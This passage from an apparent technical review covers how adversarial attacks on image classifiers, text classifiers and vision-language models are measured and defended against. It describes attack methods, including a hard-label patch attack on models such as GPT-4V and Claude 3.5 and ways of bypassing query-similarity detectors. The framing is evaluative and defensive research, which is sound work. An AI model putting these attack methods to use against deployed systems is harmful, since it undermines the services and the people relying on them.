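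A series of pictures with gradually thicker fog provides a closer control. Dünkel and colleagues trained small add-ons to Stable Diffusion, one for each class and type of change, with an adjustable strength. Pictures generated from the same random start keep roughly the same layout as the strength rises, so each series includes a fog-free version of the same scene. The researchers call the lowest strength at which the classifier gets a picture wrong its *failure point*. A tester could have people label the same series. If the classifier fails on a picture of a dog at a strength of 1.5 and people stop recognising the dog only at 2.5, the pictures in between are valid failures.

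This still doesn't prove that the fog caused the error. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may change other things along with the named feature, because of biases in its training data. An alteration can also make a second label arguably correct. Errors on their cartoon pictures rose abruptly at a strength of 1.5, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have chosen "comic book", an ImageNet class that arguably fits a dog drawn as a cartoon.

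### CLIP as a judge

Many testers use CLIP's similarity score to check that an image fits its label because this is much cheaper than asking people. The score is weak evidence if it also guided the search, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' prompt search, because pictures that CLIP scores too highly would then count as successes, including some in which people can't find the animal. Sentence encoders have the same problem on text.

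A CLIP filter can also make an attack look weaker than it is if CLIP fails on the same pictures as the victim model. Suppose people see a dog in each of 100 foggy pictures, and the victim gets 40 wrong. If CLIP rejects 30 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60, 64 pictures remain, with 10 errors. The measured error rate falls from 40% to about 16%, even though every rejected picture was valid. Hu and colleagues object to model judges because a model judge limits the test to pictures on which it is itself robust.

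Dünkel and colleagues tested such a filter on generated pictures they had labelled by hand. Filtering by CLIP's similarity between the picture and the class name removed 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the class, but also 36% of those that did. Their own filter uses four checks and removes a picture if two fail. Two checks compare the picture with text, and two compare it with the unaltered version using features from CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. This filter removed 88% of the invalid pictures and only 12% of the valid ones.

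The difference is large when most pictures are valid, and the published accuracy figures imply that only a few percent of the labelled pictures were invalid. If 40 of 1,000 pictures were invalid, the CLIP filter would remove 36 of them and about 346 valid ones, while the combined filter would remove 35 invalid and about 115 valid ones. The valid pictures that CLIP rejected tended to be hard to classify, so ResNet-50 seemed more robust to the changes with the CLIP filter than on the hand-labelled set. With no filter, it seemed much less robust than on that set.

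### Checks by people

Dünkel and colleagues also asked people to check their finished benchmark and found that about 1% of the pictures did not show the named class, a low rate for generated images. In Prabhu and colleagues' earlier test of edited photographs, people found the original label implausible for 5% of them.

A 1% rate of invalid pictures matters more when the measured effect is small. One version of ResNet-50 misclassified 9% of the benchmark's pictures before any change and 28% at the strongest setting, so a few invalid pictures could explain little of the increase. Wiles and colleagues found that a classifier called a fly on a flower a bee in only 0.72% of generated pictures. If 1% of those pictures had actually shown a bee, they could have accounted for every error.

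*SCOOTER* includes a much larger study of a different question, whether people can tell altered photographs from real ones. Its 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The altered photographs came from six attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise. Average ratings were between 0.59 and 1.03 for the real photographs and between −1.69 and −0.52 for the altered ones. For every attack, the difference was much larger than the 0.2 points that Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted as practically equivalent.

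These ratings don't measure how many pictures kept their label. That is a serious gap for ACA, a diffusion-based attack with a 42.8% success rate. Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object in an abstract form. Some of its successes may therefore be invalid.

Automatic measures were poor substitutes for the human ratings. A combined ranking from eight image measures put the recolouring attack NCF first, although people rated its pictures lowest. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the pictures from four attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. People also found AdvPP's pictures the hardest to detect, so a model judge may fail on the pictures that are most convincing to people.

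The blind rating procedure for text also works for pictures if a colour-vision test is added. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, 104 of the 599 people invited failed a short test even though all had reported normal colour vision. Some probably failed through inattention, which is also a good reason to exclude them.

### Which wrong labels count

ImageNet has separate labels for many dog breeds. If thick fog makes a classifier call a husky a malamute, the label is wrong, but few people could tell the two apart in fog either. This is why Hu and colleagues ignore confusions between two kinds of shark in their harder task. They argue that an attack free to draw any picture can cause such errors too easily, so the errors are weak evidence of what the attack could do in practice.

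Their broader categories come from WordNet's hierarchy, which places "husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "canine". They remove overly broad categories by hand, choose a low-level category on each remaining path, and drop any chosen category that lies under another. With "dog" as the category, "malamute" is an acceptable label for a husky and "timber wolf" is an error. With "canine", both are acceptable. The hierarchy makes the boundary explicit, but someone still has to choose it. The hierarchy also doesn't help with the dog behind the fence, because "fence" is far from "dog" in it.

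Broader categories lowered the success rate of Hu and colleagues' own attack by 14 to 18 points, depending on the surrogate model. Other attacks did not change consistently:

| Attack | Surrogate | Success, exact labels | Success, broader labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (noise) | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 22.8% |
| MI-FGSM (noise) | ConvNeXt-T | 44.9% | 46.4% |
| SD-NAE (diffusion) | ConvNeXt-T | 67.3% | 36.1% |
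| VENOM (diffusion) | ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |

A stricter definition of error shouldn't make an attack more successful, so something else must have changed. The two tests used different prompts, since the broader task names both the category and the specific label. Scoring the same images under both rules would isolate the effect of the taxonomy.

Hu and colleagues also make an ordinary partner for each adversarial picture, and their success rate is

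(pairs with a correctly classified partner and a misclassified adversarial picture) / (pairs with a correctly classified partner).

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and exact labels, the classifiers got only 15.1% of the adversarial pictures right, which would be a success rate of about 85% without this control. The formula gives 62.0%, so 38% of the adversarial pictures with a correctly classified partner were still classified correctly. Those pictures make up at most 15.1% of the total, so the classifiers got at most about 40% of the ordinary partners right (0.151/0.38). The same calculation gives at most 68% for broader labels. These limits are approximate because the figures are averages over six classifiers, but they suggest that many of the adversarial pictures would have been misclassified without any attack.

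Hu and colleagues also measure the visual distance between the two pictures, reasoning that an attack is less likely to fool a local comparison than a judge of the whole scene. If the partner picture is classified correctly and the distance is small, the adversarial picture is more likely to still show the right object. This isn't guaranteed, because removing a faraway dog also changes the picture very little.

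### Answers in free text

Vision-language models can answer with a sentence instead of a fixed label, so the tester has to decide what counts as a changed answer. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the text these models return. The attack divides the picture into 49 squares and blanks each in turn to see how much the answer changes. It then replaces up to four of the most sensitive squares with noise, which it refines by querying the model.

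Ai and colleagues count an *untargeted* attack as successful if the model's answer differs at all from its answer to the original picture. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the answer exactly matches a text chosen in advance, such as "Unknown". Their algorithm, however, uses a different test, the cosine similarity between two texts' vectors from CLIP's text encoder. An untargeted attack stops when similarity to the original answer falls below 0.6, and a targeted one stops when similarity to the chosen text rises above 0.8.

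Exact matching and judged meaning can give very different success rates. Suppose a model describes the original picture as "A dog standing in fog", and 100 altered versions produce these invented answers:

| Answer | Number | Different text? | Different meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog standing in fog" | 10 | No | No |
| "A dog stands in the mist" | 50 | Yes | No |
| "A foggy field" | 15 | Yes | Depends on the rule |
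| "A sheep standing in fog" | 25 | Yes | Yes |

The untargeted success rate is 90% by exact matching. By meaning it is 25%, or 40% if leaving out the dog counts as an error. For targeted attacks, exact matching instead understates the success rate. If 20 of 100 answers are "Unknown" and another 40 are variants such as "The subject is unknown", the targeted success rate is 20% by exact matching and 60% by meaning.

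A control experiment by Ai and colleagues shows why the literal untargeted definition is too loose. When they blanked squares in the images without adding noise, similarity to the original answers averaged between 0.91 and 0.93. Because the average was below 1, at least some answers used different words, and the literal definition would count those cases as successful attacks. Ai and colleagues say the control fails to meet the adversarial condition, which makes sense only under the similarity rule.

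The similarity rule may be too strict. Before the attack, the models' answers had an average similarity of 0.37 to 0.52 to "Unknown", so unrelated texts can score well above zero. An answer may therefore have to become almost unrelated to the original to fall below 0.6, and "A sheep standing in fog" might not qualify.

Ai and colleagues mostly report average similarities, which can't be converted into success rates. Targeted attacks averaged 0.759 on GPT-4V and 0.772 on Claude 3.5, both below the 0.8 threshold, so at least some attacks failed by the algorithm's own rule. One comparison lists a success rate of 0.81 after 150 queries, without stating the criterion for success. That query count is also puzzling, because a single step of the published method tests 200 changes to the noise.

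CLIP both guides this attack and scores its results. Ai and colleagues tried a second text encoder and got almost the same averages, such as 0.842 instead of 0.835 on BLIP-2. This would be good evidence that the scores don't depend on CLIP if the second encoder had only rescored the answers from the original attack. But if it also guided a new attack, the stopping rule would produce an average just above 0.8 anyway. The published description doesn't make clear which they did.

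A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking a question with a short answer, such as "Which animal is in the picture?", and deciding before the attack how to score the likely answers. "Dog" and any breed of dog could count as correct, "sheep" as wrong, and "an animal" or a refusal as separate categories. For longer descriptions, people should compare each answer with the picture as well as with the original answer, because a changed description may still be accurate. The tester should also send the unaltered picture several times, because some models generate answers partly at random, so their answers can change without any attack.

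## Testing defences against label-only attacks

A service can easily stop returning class probabilities, but this does little to protect the model. Guo and colleagues attacked BERT with label-only attacks and two score-based attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, under the same query budgets. TextBugger misspells words as well as replacing them. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of LBA's valid success, which is its success rate multiplied by the share of its texts that volunteers assigned the original label.

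| Dataset | Queries | TextFooler | TextBugger | Label-only attacks | LBA, estimated valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 100 | 51.9% | 58.9% | 93.6% | 66% |
| IMDB | 700 | 66.0% | 69.8% | 88.8% | 80% |

Even if every text from the score-based attacks were valid, LBA would still have more valid successes on both datasets. Probabilities still sometimes help a little, and an attacker who has them can always ignore them and run LBA. With 500 queries per text, the best score-based attack that Yu and colleagues tried fooled BERT on 72.0% of MultiNLI pairs, compared with 68.3% for TextHacker.

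### Training on altered texts

*Adversarial training* adds altered inputs to the training data, each with its original label. Maheshwary and colleagues ran HLGA on 10% of the training texts from IMDB and SNLI, retrained BERT with the altered texts added, and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose by 15% and the share of words changed rose by 10%, presumably in percentage points. If so, BERT's accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews would be about 16%, and the attack still succeeded on more than four in five of the reviews that BERT classified correctly before the attack. They do not report accuracy on unaltered texts, so it is unknown whether this modest gain came with a loss of accuracy there.

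Invalid attacks also make bad training data. Based on the human checks described earlier, up to 8% of the added SNLI pairs may have had the wrong label, and the share could be about 30% for LBA's MR texts. Before retraining, a defender should therefore remove texts whose meaning has changed.

Running a full text attack throughout training is slow, so many methods alter the word vectors instead. If v holds the vectors of a text and y is its label, they choose the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of

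max loss(f_θ(v + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner step looks for the small change δ that most increases the model's error, and the outer step trains the model to resist it. The changed word vectors usually match no real word, so a model can learn to resist them and still fail when words are replaced with synonyms.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compares several training methods. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on SST-2 film-review sentences. PGD and FreeLB alter word vectors. Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence, and the two versions of TTSO change how the model converts its outputs to probabilities during training.

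| Training method | Accuracy before attack | After TextFooler | After TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1.0× |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3× |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6× |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 44.8% | 1.1× |
| TTSO | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1× |
| TTSO++ | 94.8% | 48.9% | 59.9% | 1.1× |

PGD takes over six times as long as ordinary training and gains only one point against TextFooler. None of these methods reduces ordinary accuracy on SST-2, and the losses elsewhere are small. On MR, for example, RoBERTa's accuracy falls from 88.7% to 87.6% with TTSO++.

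TTSO's large gains need a further test because TextFooler and TextBugger both rely on probabilities. TTSO divides the network's raw outputs by a *temperature* of 10 during training, so the network has to learn much larger outputs to become equally confident. Suppose the output for "positive" exceeds the output for "negative" by 30, and deleting "charming" reduces the gap to 20. With the division, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.88, so the attacker can see that the word matters. Without the division, the probability rounds to 1.00000000 both times. A score-based attack would then fail for lack of guidance, even if a suitable synonym existed.

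Raina and colleagues called this an illusion of robustness in 2024. Wang and Lin argue that TTSO counters this illusion by correcting the model's confidence, but their two attacks can't rule it out. A label-only attack could, because the label depends only on which output is larger, and temperature doesn't change that.

TTSO++ also differs very little from TTSO. It adds half the entropy of the model's prediction to the temperature of 10. With two classes, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature never exceeds 10.35. Such a small change is a weak explanation for a gain of three points.

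### Guarantees for listed synonyms

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) shows how to prove that no combination of listed synonyms can change the label of a given text. The method, *interval bound propagation*, finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the word vectors in a synonym set. These ranges form a box that contains every permitted replacement. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range each value in the network could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other, the label can't change. One calculation covers all 10¹⁷ texts in the ten-word example from the first section.

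The ranges are often wider than necessary. If x lies between 0.2 and 0.9, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as independent and gives a range from −0.7 to 0.7. In a deep network this extra width accumulates until the final range is too wide to prove anything. The 2019 method therefore trained its networks to keep the ranges narrow, and those networks were much smaller than BERT.

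*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) works with any classifier because it needs only labels. It makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each with random synonyms, and returns the label that gets the most votes. Suppose a review contains "charming", and the vote chooses evenly among five words:

| Word in the review | Words the vote chooses from |
|---|---|
| "charming" | "charming", "cute", "delightful", "lovely", "pleasant" |
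| "cute" | "charming", "cute", "delightful", "lovely", "pretty" |

Of the copies made from the original review, 92% get the label "positive". An attacker replaces "charming" with "cute". The two sets share four of their five words, so only the copies that used "pleasant" are different, and they now use "pretty". In the worst case, all of those copies, which make up 20% of the total, change from positive to negative. At least 72% are still labelled positive, so the majority label can't change.

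If the attacker replaces two words whose sets overlap by the same amount, 64% of the copies (0.8 × 0.8) are unaffected. The other 36% could all change, leaving at least 56% positive. With three replacements, 48.8% could change, leaving as few as 43.2% positive, so the guarantee covers any two such replacements but not three.

The 92% is an estimate from a sample. With 100 copies, a standard 95% bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true share at 80% or more, which guarantees the label for one replacement but not for two. With 1,000 copies, the bound is 88%, which guarantees the label for two replacements again, but the service has to run its classifier 1,000 times for each query.

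Both guarantees cover only the listed synonyms, so they don't apply if an attacker moves a clause, paraphrases the sentence, or uses a synonym missing from the defender's list. Wang and Lin therefore left out defences that need a synonym list, arguing that a defender shouldn't have to know how the attacker chooses words. Making the list longer would also make the classifier worse, because most neighbours in the counter-fitted space are not true synonyms. For example, the guarantee could require that "heroine" and "smack" always get the same label.

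### Query limits and detectors

A query limit reduces the quality of the altered texts more than it reduces the success of label-only attacks. When Guo and colleagues cut the budget on MR from 150 queries to 50, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 73.2% to 13.7%, but the label-only attacks' success rate fell only from 94.6% to 90.7%. The share of words HQA-Attack had to change rose from 14.4% to 25.2%. For LBA, which wastes fewer queries, it rose only from 12.1% to 14.0%, so better attacks are already weakening this defence.

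A query limit reduces success more when the attacker may change only a few words. LimeAttack, which can change at most 10% of the words, succeeded against BERT on 39.3% of MR reviews with 1,000 queries and 29.2% with 100. But the limit may not hinder an attacker who can use any review. If every attempt uses its whole budget, each success takes about 2,540 queries with the larger limit and 340 with the smaller one, so it is more efficient to give up early and try another review. The limit mainly protects against attackers who need one particular text to succeed.

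A query limit is also hard to enforce. A customer who classifies a million different reviews needs a million queries, so the service has to limit the number of versions of one text rather than the total number of queries. To do that, it has to recognise similar queries, including those sent from different accounts.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) does this for images. It rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear, then computes a short code, or *hash*, for each of many overlapping stretches of pixels. It keeps a selection of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. If a new image shares enough hashes with an earlier one from any account, the service can reject it. An attacker searching along the decision boundary has to send hundreds of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do.

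The same idea would work on text by comparing runs of words. A 20-word review contains 18 overlapping three-word runs, and replacing one word changes at most three of them. Successive queries from a synonym attack would therefore share at least 15 runs, even after the text has moved far from the original. An attack that rewrites the sentence with a language model may produce queries that share almost none, and it can finish in about ten queries. The detector could compare sentence vectors instead, but it might then also flag separate customers who make the same complaint. Guo and colleagues don't test LBA against a detector.

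Researchers have also defeated detectors of this kind with attacks designed to avoid them. An attacker can bypass the detector by preparing the text elsewhere and sending only the finished version, as *Q-FAKER*, a query-free attack from 2025, does. The attack then depends on transfer, which is unreliable.

### Training on fog and snow

Image classifiers trained to resist pixel noise still failed on most of the generated animals and edited photographs in earlier sections, partly because of the size of the changes. Fog, for example, mixes every pixel with white. A 30% mix raises a dark value of 50 to 111.5, a change of 61.5, while the standard noise test described earlier allowed a change of 4. Training with a noise limit of 61.5 wouldn't solve the problem, because changes that large can also hide the object or draw a different one, and the classifier would have to give the same label to pictures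 of different things.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that noise training improved robustness to fine-grained noise but reduced robustness to fog and low contrast, which change large areas of an image smoothly.

The more direct remedy is to train on the edits. In *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) use language models to describe settings the dataset could include, then edit the training photographs to match. A filter removes edits that change too little or damage the object. Classifiers trained on the resulting data did better than those trained with ordinary augmentation or with pictures generated from text alone, including on photographs from unfamiliar settings. Generated edits can therefore improve accuracy on real pictures, but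 the study doesn't show whether the classifiers would resist a search for new failures.

The filter needs care, because one based on CLIP similarity can remove many of the valid but difficult pictures that the classifier most needs.

A test should also include conditions not in the training data. A classifier trained on fog should be tested on new foggy images to see whether it learned that condition, and on snowy ones to see whether the benefit extends further. Combinations of conditions, such as those that led a classifier to mistake minivans for snowplows, need separate tests.

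### A fair test

Testing a defence requires a new attack on the defended model. Reusing texts altered to fool the original model tests only whether they transfer to the defended one, and can make almost any change to the model look like a defence. For example, an undefended convolutional network correctly labelled most of the IMDB reviews that HLGA had altered to fool BERT. When Maheshwary and colleagues attacked that kind of network directly, its accuracy fell to 0.0%.

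The attack should also be tested with the defence running. If the service votes over random copies of an input, each voted label should count as one query, however many times the classifier runs. Random answers can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Suppose a voting classifier mislabels a certain kind of altered text on 10% of queries. An attacker who submits 20 such texts has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong label, but the text that produced it will usually get the right label next time. The tester should submit each final text several times and count it as a success only if the label is usually wrong.

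Testers should attack every version of the model with the same texts, query budget and limits on the altered text. *OASIS* combines these limits in a rule that testers could reuse for defences. They should also run several attacks, since different attacks succeed on different texts, and count a text as protected only if all of them fail. They should repeat the test at several query budgets, because a defence may delay an attack without preventing it. If the defence uses a detector, testers should count rejected queries towards the budget and report how often the detector rejects ordinary users.

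A drop in ordinary accuracy may not show up in the success rate, because that rate leaves out inputs the model already gets wrong. The first row below uses the invented example from the section on judging texts, and the second adds an invented defence.

| Model | Correct before attack | Valid successes | Valid success rate | Correct and not validly fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 900 of 1,000 | 270 | 30% | 630 |
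| Defended | 800 of 1,000 | 160 | 20% | 640 |

With the defence, the model classifies only ten more reviews correctly under attack, although the defence seems to prevent a third of the successful attacks. The model also makes 100 more mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Wang and Lin left generative models such as Llama 3 8B out of their benchmark for a similar reason, since a low attack success rate means little if the model was inaccurate to begin with.

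People should judge the validity of successful texts from both the defended and undefended models, because a defence can change the share that is valid. If the attacker has to alter more words to fool the defended model, a larger share of the successful texts may have changed in meaning. Multiplying both success rates by the undefended model's share of valid texts would then understate how well the defence works.
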